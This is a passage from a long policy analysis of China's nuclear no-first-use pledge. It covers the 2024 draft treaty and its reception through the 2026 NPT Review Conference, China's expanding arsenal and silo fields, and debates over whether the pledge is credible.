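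No known deployment changed because of the 1994 or 1998 pledges. According to *Chinese perspectives on nuclear arms control*, China, unlike Russia and the United States, is under no international arms control regime that would stop it from modernising and expanding its nuclear forces, and neither pledge changed that. In the 1990s China was developing smaller warheads for a new generation of solid-fuelled missiles. The test ban it signed in September 1996, two months after its last nuclear test, restricted its weapons work more than either pledge did, although China has never ratified it.

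The pledges formally lasted. China and Russia reaffirmed theirs, but their relations were improving, so it was under little strain. The 1998 pledge between the United States and China faced a harder test in early 2002, when the press reported on a secret American nuclear review. According to Pan, the review listed China among seven possible targets and considered using nuclear weapons in a war over Taiwan. This did not necessarily break the pledge, since a government can keep plans for striking a country without keeping its missiles targeted there day to day. In January 2022 the leaders of all five NPT nuclear states said again that none of their weapons were aimed at each other or at anyone else. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. Because such a pledge is compatible with detailed plans for nuclear war, it can survive a great deal of hostility, and its survival is little evidence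 of how restrained the governments are.

Chinese writers nevertheless treat the pledges as first steps. In IISS's *Evaluating Current Arms Control Proposals* (2024), Dai Huaicheng, who heads the staff of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, argues that the statements of 1994, 1998 and 2022 show that talks on a no-first-use treaty are practical if the five nuclear-weapon states have enough political will. Pan argues that if all five renounced first use, each would need fewer new weapons, and deep and irreversible cuts would become feasible. But of Dai's three examples, only the 1994 statement with Russia contains a no-first-use promise. The 1998 agreement is, if anything, evidence against Dai's argument, because Washington accepted only the part that left its options open and still has not accepted the rest 28 years later. Pan's reasoning remains untested because the five have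 never all made the pledge.

Alberque calls China's 1994 effort public relations, meant to counter criticism of its nuclear tests. By this account, China offered a promise about its future conduct instead of halting its tests, as the other four nuclear powers already had. A Chinese critic could make a similar complaint about 1998, when the United States offered non-targeting instead of no first use. It is more doubtful that non-targeting also displaced limits on weapons, since Berger's long account of the summit mentions no American proposal to limit or inspect Chinese nuclear forces.

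The same summit did produce an agreement on trade that included inspections. The United States wanted to check that buyers in China were not diverting supercomputers and other advanced equipment to military use. Two weeks before the summit, Chinese officials were still objecting that compulsory inspections after delivery would violate China's sovereignty. In Beijing they agreed to a procedure for visits to confirm that the goods were where they were supposed to be. China wanted the equipment and the United States could refuse to sell it, whereas in the nuclear talks neither government had offered the other anything comparable in exchange for access.

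## The 2024 treaty proposal and its reception up to 2026

China never published its 1994 draft treaty, but in 2024 it made the main terms of a new one public. In late February, Sun Xiaobo, head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, called on the nuclear powers to sign a no-first-use treaty, according to TASS's *Russia hails China’s initiative on non-use of nuclear weapons first*. China set out the terms in less than a page of a working paper dated 12 July, written for a Geneva meeting to prepare for the 2026 NPT Review Conference.

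### The four clauses

The central duty, in part (b) of the text on the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs website, is not to use nuclear weapons first "against another State Party at any time and under any circumstances". China addressed the proposal to the five NPT nuclear states, so each party would owe this duty only to the other four, whereas China's own pledge protects every country. The United States could still use nuclear weapons first against North Korea without breaking the treaty. China made no provision for India, Pakistan, North Korea or Israel, so the treaty would not apply to a war between India and Pakistan.

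The words "against another State Party" also create a problem for American allies. If China attacked Japan with a nuclear weapon, it would not break the treaty, because Japan would not be a party. An American nuclear reply would be the first use against a party, so the draft, read literally, would forbid it. China may not have intended this, and negotiators could fix it with a few words. China already rules out such an attack in its separate assurance to non-nuclear states, which it calls unconditional, but that assurance is a declaration that the treaty would not make binding.

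In part (b), each party would promise only to support the early conclusion of a separate treaty protecting non-nuclear states. In a companion paper of the same date, *Security assurances* (2024), China asked the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus, to start work on that treaty. Until the treaty was ready, China wanted every nuclear state to give non-nuclear states an unconditional assurance by public declaration.

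Part (c) lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The wording matches the NPT's, but the NPT also requires a departing state to give three months' notice and explain its decision, which the draft does not. A government considering the use of nuclear weapons would almost certainly believe that its supreme interests were at stake, so it could legally leave the treaty in exactly the kind of crisis the treaty is meant to address.

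Part (d) makes the treaty permanent and bans reservations, the formal exceptions that states attach when they join, which makes it stricter than the Geneva Protocol, which allowed them. If the United States signed China's treaty, it could not keep the option of answering a biological attack with nuclear weapons.

China would also accept a political statement by the five nuclear-weapon states instead of a treaty. Dai Huaicheng of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, writing in the IISS collection, calls a joint statement "theoretically low-hanging fruit". If the five could not agree on one, Dai suggests that the other four consider making statements separately or in smaller groups. A statement would presumably contain the no-first-use promise without the rules on withdrawal and reservations.

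### What the draft does not require

The draft does not require the parties to declare their weapons or admit inspectors. It sets no limit on forces and creates no body to hear complaints. It also does not define "use", leaving open whether a warning shot over the ocean would count. In its companion paper on security assurances, China asks nuclear states to lower their alert levels and bring home any weapons they keep abroad. Outsiders could partly check these changes, but China put neither request in the draft.

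Amy Woolf, an American arms-control specialist, reviews the proposal in the IISS collection and sees it as little more than a statement of intent. American policy is that verification must let the parties "detect such violations in time to respond effectively", and Woolf concludes that a treaty could meet this standard only if it required states to change their forces and war plans. Each party would have to show that it had made the changes and was not preparing to reverse them. Woolf expects China to refuse, since it has rejected openness about its forces, but thinks the other four would probably hesitate too, because they want to be able to launch promptly. If Woolf is right, a no-first-use treaty with real verification would probably fail even if China proposed it.

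China does not reject verification in principle. *Give Full Play to the Role of the NPT*, an April 2025 working paper from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls verification an important guarantee for nuclear disarmament and says that its form should depend on the purpose of each agreement. Jiang Tianjiao, a Chinese scholar, reports in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) that China's disarmament ambassador has offered to discuss definitions and verification of the no-first-use treaty with the other four NPT nuclear-weapon states. But Shen Jian, an earlier disarmament ambassador, told a UN committee in October 2024 that no first use "requires maintaining a certain level of ambiguity" about the arsenal, so that a small force can survive an attack (China Daily, 2024). Any verification that China accepted would therefore have to work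 without revealing much about how many weapons it has or where they are.

### How the other four replied

American officials at first sounded willing to talk. In April 2024 Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, said that the United States was open to considering the idea, which The Diplomat's *Is the US Finally Taking China’s NFU Seriously?* (2024) described as a first. Arms Control Today's *Biden Arms Policy Stays Course Despite Buildup* reports that Pranay Vaddi, a White House arms-control official, said soon afterwards that the government would not "shy away" from discussing it. Bonnie Jenkins, an under-secretary of state, was more sceptical, asking in the Senate in May how the idea fitted with China's growing arsenal and adding, "how sincere are they?" *The NPT* (2024), by the British campaign group Salisbury CND, quotes the exchange from Reuters.

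The American tone hardened after the Geneva meeting. A State Department official told The Washington Times (2024) that China's "rapid and opaque buildup" cast doubt on its motives. The official said that American diplomats in Geneva had asked their Chinese counterparts about entering arms talks and received no response. Marshall Billingslea, who had been President Trump's arms-control envoy, told the newspaper that the United States might use nuclear weapons first in some situations and that China needed to understand this. Inspections would at least partly answer the official's doubts about Chinese motives, but they would not address Billingslea's objection, because he wanted the United States to keep the option of first use.

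The British government has commented more on China's pledge than on the proposed treaty. In March 2026 Carns, a defence minister, told Parliament in a written answer that Britain did not find the pledge credible (*China*, Carns 2026). Carns thought it "extremely unlikely" that any nuclear state would be unwilling to use its weapons in extreme circumstances. By that reasoning, no country's pledge could be credible, including one from Britain. UK Defence Journal reports that Britain keeps its own policy deliberately ambiguous.

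France seems to have said little in public about the treaty. At the 2026 conference it instead supported talks among the five about their doctrines. France would find the treaty hard to sign because its doctrine allows a single nuclear strike as a final warning before a larger exchange.

Russia gave the most polite response. Sergey Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, welcomed the idea in March 2024. In April his colleague Vladimir Yermakov was more guarded, saying that it had to be seen in "the overall context of the military and political reality", according to TASS's *No plans for Russia-US debate on China’s non-aggression idea for nuclear powers*. By August, Ryabkov saw "grains of reason" in the proposal and referred questions about its fate to the Western governments that had rejected it, according to TASS's *Russia in touch with China over idea of no-first-use agreement*.

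Nikolai Sokov, the Russian contributor to the IISS collection, explains why Western rejection of the treaty suits Moscow. The treaty conflicts with Russian doctrine, which since 2000 has allowed limited nuclear use against an enemy that is winning a regional war with conventional forces. But Russia depends on Chinese support in its confrontation with the West and does not want to refuse China openly. Because Western governments have refused first, Russia does not have to choose. Sokov points out that if Washington accepted the treaty, even tentatively, Moscow would be in a difficult position. Russia's praise for the treaty is therefore weak evidence that it would sign.

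### Outside support and the 2026 Review Conference

China has more support among states without nuclear weapons. In its 2024 paper, China cited calls for no-first-use policies by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the African Union and the New Agenda Coalition, a group of six countries that includes Brazil and Ireland. It also cited the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, but did not claim that he or any of these groups had endorsed its draft treaty. The Non-Aligned Movement, to which 117 of the NPT's 191 parties belong, made a similar call in 2026 but described no first use as "an interim measure and not as a substitute to nuclear disarmament". The call shows that the idea is popular, but the countries making it would not have to give up any of their own weapons or war plans.

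China renewed its proposal in an April 2025 working paper, which described a treaty or joint statement as "a logical first step" in carrying out the five leaders' 2022 declaration that nobody can win a nuclear war. A month later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued that the proposal could answer American and European doubts about "credibility". A treaty would bind China more firmly than its no-first-use pledge does, but it would give the doubters no new way to check whether China was complying, and part (c) would make leaving easy. The ministry's *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026), published in April as the Review Conference began, repeated the request and added nothing to the four clauses.

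In his speech to the conference on 29 April (Sun, 2026, *Statement by Sun Xiaobo*), Sun asked the nuclear states to show "political courage" on the treaty. He also said China had no interest in an American proposal for multilateral arms talks.

The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft of the final document on 6 May. It called on all nuclear-weapon states to promise no first use and to take "doctrinal and force posture measures to this effect" (Salisbury CND, *President of the NPT Review Conference responds to push for NFU*, 2026). The call for these measures went further than China's proposed treaty, since it would have asked states to arrange their forces to match the promise. Salisbury CND traces it to experts and non-nuclear countries who had heard the doubts about China's sincerity and wanted to strengthen no-first-use pledges instead of dropping them.

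Viet's second revision dropped the no-first-use sentence, as Elbahtimy (2026) noted in *The Clock Ticks Down* during the talks, and the fourth revision did not restore it. According to Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the five nuclear states, including China, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their weapons. Viet had moved the negotiations into closed session, so it is unclear who objected to the no-first-use sentence, or whether China defended the half about force posture.

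The conference failed mainly over Iran, not no first use. The Americans insisted on a paragraph saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused it and objected that the conference president had dropped language condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. On 22 May Viet decided not to put the document to the conference. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also treats Iran as the main cause, but notes other disputes that might have prevented agreement. The American delegate said that his government had been ready to accept the fourth revision, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). If Iran had given way, the conference might have adopted a document that did not mention no first use.

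On 16 October 2026, the anniversary of China's first test, its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a UN committee that other nuclear states should give up deterrence based on first use and that China's own policy was unchanged. Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026) does not mention the proposed treaty, though a short news report may have left it out. Jiang suggests that if the other nuclear states keep refusing to talk, China could take a draft to the UN General Assembly, where it would probably win wide support. That would not oblige any nuclear state to sign. A UN conference adopted the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons with the backing of 122 countries, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

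### Whether China timed its offers to distract

William Alberque's 2025 paper for Pacific Forum is the fullest attack on the proposal. Alberque argues that China has made its best-known offers when it had conduct of its own to draw attention away from. In 1964 it had just tested a bomb after years of condemning other countries' nuclear weapons. In 1994 it was refusing to join the testing moratorium that the Soviet Union began in 1991 and the three Western nuclear powers later joined. In 2024 it was expanding its arsenal quickly and declining to discuss limits. In Alberque's view, China uses the offers to present itself as responsible and to delay any response by other countries.

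China made its no-first-use pledge in 1964, on the day of its first nuclear test. The timing is consistent with the pledge being an excuse for the test, but a sincere government would probably have chosen the same day, since a country can hardly promise not to use a weapon first before it has one. China had also called for a summit on abolishing nuclear weapons fifteen months earlier, when it had no test to excuse.

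The 1994 dates are weaker evidence of a link between the draft treaty and China's nuclear tests than they first appear. China sent out the draft in January 1994, between tests on 5 October 1993 and 10 June 1994. But it carried out seven tests between October 1993 and July 1996, so any day in that period was within about five months of one. Alberque also mentions a test one day after the 1995 NPT conference ended, but that test took place on 15 May, three days after the conference and more than a year after China had circulated the draft. China also kept the draft private, which is odd if it was meant to win over the public, although China may have been aiming at governments.

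The pattern is weakened further because China has asked for no-first-use promises so often that some requests were bound to fall at awkward moments. It also asked in 1971, 1982 and 1992, and again in 1998, two years after it stopped testing. A contributor to The Japan Times who has spent more than twenty years at meetings with Chinese counterparts writes that China urges the policy on others "at every conference and meeting, official and otherwise".

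The 2024 case is harder to test because a build-up lasts for years. Outside researchers had found large new fields of missile silos in satellite photographs in 2021, three years before the working paper, so if China meant to distract from that news, it acted late. The diplomatic calendar explains the July timing, since the NPT meeting opened on 22 July and China was about to start coordinating the five states' regular talks. The State Department official quoted in The Washington Times made a narrower charge, that China made the proposal after suspending arms-control consultations with the United States and was trying to deflect the blame. But China announced the suspension on 17 July, five days after the date on the working paper and almost five months after Sun had first called for the treaty.

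So the dates do little to support the claim of distraction. Alberque's argument that China offers the treaty in place of other measures is stronger, and Sun's speech of April 2026 is a clear example. Alberque says that if China wanted disarmament, it could instead declare its warhead total or a planned ceiling, say what mix of weapons it intends to build, stop producing fissile material for them, accept American arms talks and stop acting aggressively towards its neighbours. Dai answers that governments with doubts about the pledge should start talks and raise them there. That answer is less convincing because China broke off its talks with Washington the same summer.

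### Whether a treaty would weaken deterrence

Alberque's second objection, which does not depend on China's motives, is that if nuclear states gave up first use, a country with stronger conventional forces could attack a weaker one without fearing a nuclear reply. NATO relied on that fear to deter a larger Soviet army, South Korea has relied on it against the North, and Pakistan relies on it against India. China might be more willing to invade Taiwan if it knew that the United States would not use nuclear weapons. Alberque adds that a pledge would let states use chemical or biological weapons without risking nuclear retaliation. Woolf partly agrees, and thinks a mutual pledge could intensify a regional war and so make nuclear use more likely.

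Several of these examples apply to no-first-use pledges in general but not to China's draft. Pakistan and North Korea would not be parties, so Pakistan could still threaten India and the United States could still threaten North Korea. The treaty would matter in a war between China and the United States over Taiwan or Japan, or between Russia and NATO, and American allies would lose protection in either case.

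Alberque believes that the possibility of first use has kept the peace in these places for decades. This is hard to test, because conventional forces and the fear of nuclear retaliation also helped deter war. Jiang observes that nuclear-armed states came under direct attack in eastern Europe, the Middle East and South Asia in the year before April 2026. Russia and Pakistan both reserve the right to use nuclear weapons first and were attacked anyway, although nobody tried to conquer either country.

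Keeping the option of first use has risks too. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister quoted by Salisbury CND, warns that an enemy who fears a first strike may misread a crisis and attack first. Dai thinks a treaty might allow Russia and the United States to take their missiles off launch on warning. That would reduce the danger from a false alarm, but only if each trusted the other's promise enough to change its forces, and the draft gives them little reason for that trust.

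Chinese officials and scholars consider extended deterrence itself the problem. China's companion paper of 2024 called for abolishing it. Jiang argues that it obliges the major powers to keep large arsenals and the option of first use, and proposes gradually replacing it with nuclear-weapon-free zones, binding assurances and stronger conventional guarantees. Alberque replies that American protection has kept allies from building nuclear weapons of their own. China has reason to take that seriously. In the same April 2026 speech, Sun warned at length about Japan acquiring nuclear weapons, and Japan would have a stronger motive to build them if it stopped trusting American protection.

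Alberque's two arguments are also hard to reconcile. Alberque expects China to believe that it could win a war over Taiwan with conventional forces, because it would be fighting close to its own coast with short supply lines. If China does believe this, a treaty that kept American nuclear weapons out of that war would be very valuable to it, far more so than in 1994, when its conventional forces were much weaker. The United States would have even more reason to refuse, but China would have a sound military reason to want the treaty signed and obeyed, and little reason to treat it only as a distraction.

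## Whether China's growing arsenal fits the pledge

American officials answered China's 2024 treaty proposal by pointing to its growing nuclear arsenal. The rapid growth looks like evidence against the pledge, because Chinese officers had argued for decades that a state that only meant to retaliate needed few weapons. But growth could also serve retaliation, because China's old force might not have survived an attack. The kinds of weapons China has built and the way it keeps them are therefore better evidence than the total number.

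### How many warheads China has

China does not publish the size of its arsenal. The US Department of Defense, in its annual report to Congress of 23 December 2025, put the warhead stockpile in the "low 600s" through 2024, up from the low 200s in 2020. According to *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026), the department found that production had slowed but still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

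*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, estimates that China had about 620 nuclear warheads in January 2026. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), published in July for the Federation of American Scientists, gives the same figure. Because the lead authors are the same, these count as one estimate. The researchers use satellite images, military parades, official statements and what officials tell them privately to work out how many launchers China has, then assign warheads to them.

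The researchers reach a total above 600 with that method only by assigning up to 160 warheads to China's new missile silos, which assumes that China has already made warheads for missiles it is still deploying. Without those 160, the visible force would account for about 460. The close agreement between the Pentagon and the researchers therefore depends a good deal on American intelligence that outsiders cannot check.

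American forecasts have also been far too high before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and its 1999 projection for 2020 was more than twice the Pentagon's actual count for 2020. The current forecast of 1,000 appears to extend the growth from 2019 to 2023 in a straight line. Kristensen and colleagues think China has enough plutonium and enriched uranium to reach that number, but would need to produce more to go much further. Even 1,000 warheads would be far fewer than the roughly 3,700 in the US military stockpile or the 4,400 in Russia's.

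### The silo fields

Since 2020 China has been building about 350 missile silos. Of these, 320 are in three northern desert fields, at Yumen, Hami and Yulin, and will hold solid-fuelled missiles that crews can launch quickly. The other 30 are for the older, liquid-fuelled DF-5. The Pentagon reports that China has probably loaded more than 100 of the 320. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial satellite companies and found no widespread loading, but accept that they could have missed it.

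The silos help China retaliate by increasing the number of warheads an attacker would need to destroy its missiles. They stand about three kilometres apart, so an attacker would need at least one warhead for each. An attacker that could not tell the full silos from the empty ones would have to hit them all. The United States has roughly 1,370 warheads deployed on its long-range missiles. It would need 23% of them to send one to every silo in the three fields, and 47% to send two.

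A larger arsenal also leaves more warheads after a first strike. If an American attack destroyed 90% of China's warheads and missile defences stopped 15 of the rest, China would have 5 left to retaliate with from an arsenal of 200, and 47 from an arsenal of 620. The 90% and the 15 are invented, but the example shows why a government worried about missile defences might triple its arsenal without planning to strike first.

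The silos would be much less useful for disarming the United States. China's intercontinental missiles can carry a little over 400 warheads. The United States has 400 intercontinental missiles in silos and about 970 warheads on submarines, so even if a Chinese strike destroyed every American silo, the United States could still destroy China with its submarines. China also seems to have put only one warhead on each missile in the new fields, although it has had the technology since the early 1980s to fit several. A state planning a disarming strike would want several, because each missile could then destroy several enemy missiles.

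The locations of China's missile silos are publicly known. Kristensen and Korda warn that leaders who fear losing valuable missiles to an enemy first strike may feel pressure to fire them early in a crisis. China could reduce that pressure by relying more on mobile launchers and submarines, which are harder to find, or by preparing to launch its silo-based missiles before incoming warheads arrive, and it appears to be doing both.

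### Early-warning satellites and launch on warning

China had probably put five early-warning satellites into orbit by early 2025. According to the Pentagon, they can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of its launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then confirm that the missile is coming. Requiring confirmation from two kinds of sensor makes a false alarm less likely, and the United States and Russia do the same.

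These sensors are useful for retaliation but add little to a first strike, since a state that intends to shoot first does not need to know when its enemy has fired. The main exception is missile defence. If China built good enough interceptors, the same satellites could help it shoot down missiles fired in response to a Chinese first strike.

With working sensors, China could launch on warning. The Pentagon thinks China is moving towards this posture, known in Chinese as "early warning counterstrike". One piece of evidence is that China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024, after a similar test in September 2023, as Liang (2026) reports in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. In an exercise in November 2021, a Chinese missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. Its commander ordered an immediate launch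 instead of the usual evacuation, though the published account did not specify whether the missiles were nuclear.

Launch on warning fits the purpose of the pledge better than it fits the traditional wording. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, China promised a counterstrike if it "suffers a nuclear attack", but a country that launches on warning has not yet suffered one. If the warning was correct, the enemy's warheads would probably still explode first, and few people would accuse China of breaking its promise. If the warning was false, China would start a nuclear war while believing that it was keeping its pledge. China might also mistake incoming conventional missiles for nuclear ones. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) cites Kristensen's estimate that leaders would have only a couple of minutes to decide.

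China cannot launch most of its arsenal on warning of an attack while the warheads are in storage. Kristensen and Korda estimate that about 34 of China's 620 warheads were on missiles in January 2026, up from 24 a year earlier, but say the figure is considerably uncertain. Their estimate rests partly on private remarks by American officials that Chinese submarines may carry nuclear weapons on patrol. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that Xi Jinping, who has purged the leaders of the missile force, would normally hand warheads over to the military. China is digging tunnels near the silos at Yumen and has finished others at Hami. If it stored warheads there, crews could load them much faster in a crisis, and China would not need to keep them on the missiles every day.

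### The DF-26

The DF-26 would be the most useful part of the build-up for a first strike. It is a mobile missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres, enough to reach the American bases on Guam, and it can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. By the Pentagon's count, China had 18 launchers in 2018 and has about 300 now. Kristensen and colleagues think that most of the launchers have conventional missions and that China has made perhaps 100 nuclear warheads for the missile.

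The Pentagon says that the DF-26 missile is precise enough to suit a small nuclear warhead and that China is probably developing weapons with yields below 10 kilotons, less than the Hiroshima bomb. Such a weapon would help China retaliate in proportion. If the United States used one small nuclear weapon against a Chinese invasion fleet, China could hit a military base in reply instead of having to choose between hitting a city and not replying. But China could also use the same weapon to strike the base first, hoping that the limited damage would keep the United States from escalating.

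Mount argues that buying small warheads would show that China now accepts that a nuclear war can be kept limited, an idea it long rejected. He cites a 2019 article by Fiona Cunningham and M. Taylor Fravel on Chinese strategists' views of escalation. But no one has publicly confirmed that China has deployed such a warhead on the DF-26.

### China's explanation

In November 2025 China published its fullest account of its nuclear policy in about twenty years. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, repeats the no-first-use pledge and describes China's nuclear policy as the most stable and predictable of any nuclear-weapon state. China wrote that it was improving its early warning, command and control, "missile penetration" (the ability to get past missile defences), rapid response and survivability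 to deter nuclear attacks and threats. All of these improvements make sense for a state that plans only to retaliate.

The government also wrote that it keeps its forces "at the minimum level required for national security" and would never enter a nuclear arms race. It gave no warhead count and did not mention the silo fields. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) notes that China's paper also accuses the United States of seeking "absolute strategic superiority" and of blurring the line between missile defence and attack.

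China has never defined the minimum, and it used much the same language when it had about a third as many warheads. If the minimum depends on what the United States builds, almost any expansion could fit the policy. Outsiders therefore cannot use the word "minimum" to predict how large the arsenal will become, although the explanation could still be true.

Several scholars accept the core of China's explanation. According to Cheng, Cunningham argues that China still wants to resist nuclear coercion and be sure of retaliating, and has only changed the means. In 2023, Fravel, Henrik Hiim and Magnus Trøan made a related argument about readiness. Kristensen and colleagues cite them to support the view that faster launches and new drills do not prove a shift to a more aggressive posture, because China could want to protect its forces from a surprise attack.

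Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment thinks domestic politics has also contributed to the build-up. In his view, Xi's small and loyal circle has narrowed discussion of nuclear policy and made a rapid expansion easier. If Zhao is right, Chinese experts who explain the build-up to foreigners may not know the real reasons for it.

Cheng looked for five signs that China was moving away from the pledge. Two had appeared, with more warheads on missiles and forces on higher alert, but three had not: exercises that rehearse a first strike, the pledge's disappearance from official statements and growing Chinese support for abandoning it. Cheng concludes that China still follows the policy. The count makes the evidence for that conclusion look stronger than it is, because the two signs that appeared are physical changes, while two of the three missing signs concern only what people write. The exercises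 are better evidence than the writing. Zhao reports that the missile force trains on the assumption that an enemy has already struck with nuclear weapons, including in simulated radiation, although crews trained this way could also fire first.

The build-up has also removed an obstacle to abandoning the pledge. Pan wrote in 2018 that China would first have to expand its arsenal greatly, and it has since done that. A larger force that could survive an attack might let China use a small nuclear weapon in Asia and still threaten American cities if the United States retaliated. China would then be giving up more by keeping the pledge than it did in 1964, because it would have a military option that some governments would want to keep.

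### The alleged exceptions

Foreign analysts have long suspected that the pledge has unstated exceptions, including one for Taiwan. In 1996 Sha Zukang, then China's disarmament ambassador, reportedly said that the pledge did not apply to Taiwan because it was a Chinese province and not a state. In 1999 a foreign ministry spokesman ruled out using nuclear weapons against people in Taiwan.

Taiwan's status matters more for China's negative security assurance than for its no-first-use pledge. The assurance covers non-nuclear "states" and nuclear-weapon-free zones, and China does not regard Taiwan as a state. The pledge has no such limit. A nuclear attack on the island would devastate territory China wants to govern, so the more plausible danger is Chinese nuclear use against American forces fighting nearby. The Pentagon wrote in 2024 that China would probably consider this if defeat over Taiwan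 gravely threatened Communist Party rule. Some Chinese writers firmly deny that China would abandon the pledge in such a war.

In July 2005 Zhu Chenghu, a Chinese general, told foreign reporters that China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if the United States attacked its territory with conventional missiles. The government described this as his personal view. Remarks like Zhu's show that some officers have doubts about the pledge, but an officer speaking to reporters may also be trying to frighten the United States, whatever the actual policy is.

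There is more evidence for an exception covering conventional attacks on China's nuclear forces. Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have said privately in the past China reserves the right to respond to such attacks with nuclear weapons. In a war, the United States might unintentionally destroy nuclear missiles while attacking DF-26 launchers to protect its bases. China would then have to decide whether to use its remaining nuclear weapons or risk losing them.

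A secret textbook for China's missile officers, distributed in 2004 and later leaked, lists situations in which China might lower its threshold for nuclear deterrence, including conventional attacks on nuclear facilities, energy plants or major cities. Some American and Japanese readers concluded that China had planned for a first strike. Kulacki (2014) translated the section in *China's Nuclear Threshold and No First-Use* and disagreed. In his reading, officers would announce targets and hold launch exercises to scare an attacker into stopping, but they would not fire. He thought China intended to keep this bluff secret until it was desperate.

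Two pages later, the textbook tells officers that they will launch "only after the enemy has carried out a nuclear attack against our country". This is much stronger evidence than a public statement, because the textbook was written for China's own missile crews and foreigners were not expected to read it. Officials from China's nuclear weapons laboratory also told Kulacki around 2012 that leaders were unlikely to approve even the bluff, which might provoke an enemy to strike first. However, the textbook is 22 years old and was written for a far smaller force.

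A threat of this kind would not break the no-first-use pledge, which forbids first use but not threats against another nuclear state. But the bluff would work only if the United States thought China might break its word. In *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015), Cunningham and Fravel described a milder version of this tension. They expected China to keep the pledge but leave limited ambiguity about it, partly to deter conventional attacks on its nuclear forces. That ambiguity may protect Chinese missiles, but it also gives foreign governments a reason to doubt the pledge.

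In April 2013, a Chinese defence white paper caused another alarm by leaving out the pledge. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment noted that Xi had also omitted it from a speech to the missile force the previous December. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese general, replied that the paper had a different format from earlier ones and still described the missile force's job as deterring nuclear attacks and carrying out "nuclear counterattacks". The pledge returned in the white papers of 2019 and 2025, so Yao was probably right that the policy had not changed. Cheng thinks that China now knows how closely Americans read these papers and that another omission would probably be deliberate.

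### When adversaries believe a pledge

East German military records, opened after German reunification, support the view that Soviet war plans contradicted the 1982 no-first-use pledge. The records do not prove that Soviet leaders would have struck first. Former Soviet officers said in interviews after the Cold War that by the 1980s the general staff hoped to win with conventional forces, and would have considered nuclear weapons if NATO seemed about to use its own. But NATO still had good reason to disbelieve the pledge, since the Soviet-led forces it faced were prepared to use nuclear weapons first.

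The comparison with China is only partly fair. Soviet armies in Europe had thousands of short-range battlefield nuclear weapons, and China has no known equivalent. Outsiders have also never seen China's war plans. The leaked 2004 textbook is the closest thing available, and it tells officers to follow the pledge.

Caitlin Talmadge, Lisa Michelini and Vipin Narang compared the Soviet, Chinese and Indian no-first-use pledges in *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, published in the journal International Security in 2024. They found that adversaries believed a pledge only when relations were already fairly good or when the state making it could not strike them first. From the American point of view, China's pledge increasingly meets neither condition, because relations have worsened and China's missiles have become more numerous and quicker to fire. By this account, the build-up would make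 the pledge less believable even if every new weapon were meant for retaliation.

The study is about what adversaries believe, and they can be wrong. If the United States would distrust any hostile state with capable missiles, its distrust is weak evidence about China's intentions. But the finding weakens China's case for a treaty, because a promise is least likely to reassure the governments that most need reassurance.

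Mount similarly thinks a pledge has little effect on how either country would behave in a war over Taiwan, because each side's planners must assume that the other might use nuclear weapons first. He expects more from what governments do before a crisis. An American president could order the military to develop enough conventional options that the country would never have to choose between using nuclear weapons and defeat. Mount argues that it may be easier for the United States to practise no first use this way than to declare it, because allies and Congress would object less.

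Mount also wants American and Chinese officials to discuss what the pledge means in difficult cases, such as conventional strikes on mainland China, on its nuclear command systems or on missiles that might carry nuclear warheads. The two governments held arms-control talks in November 2023, but China declined a second round. The dialogue announced in Shenzhen in November 2026 gives them another chance. An American commander deciding whether to attack a DF-26 base would benefit from knowing how China would respond, but China may prefer not to explain because the commander's uncertainty helps protect the base.

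## Requests for numerical limits and inspections, and China's answers

The United States has been asking China to negotiate limits on nuclear weapons since 2019, and China has refused each time. China used to be more specific about its conditions. In June 1982, at a UN session on disarmament, it offered to join in disarmament if the superpowers went first, and specified how much they would have to do.

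### The 1982 offer

China asked the United States and the Soviet Union each to halve their arsenals and permanently stop testing, improving and making nuclear weapons. If they did, China would do the same, according to *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*. The offer was safe, since neither superpower was likely to accept. The CIA's *China at the UN*, written before the session, predicted that China would use its stand on disarmament to set itself apart from the superpowers and "curry favor with a broad Third World constituency". China may also have acted on the principle its Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives for the policy, that disarmament "should not be monopolized by a few big powers".

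The superpowers then did much of what China had asked. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992. The United States stopped producing new warheads at about the same time, and by the mid-1990s its stockpile had fallen by about half, from roughly 23,000 in 1982. Russia made deep cuts too. The two countries did not meet the whole condition, because both went on improving their missiles and the treaty that would ban testing permanently has never entered into force. But China made no cuts in return, and at some point it stopped naming a figure.

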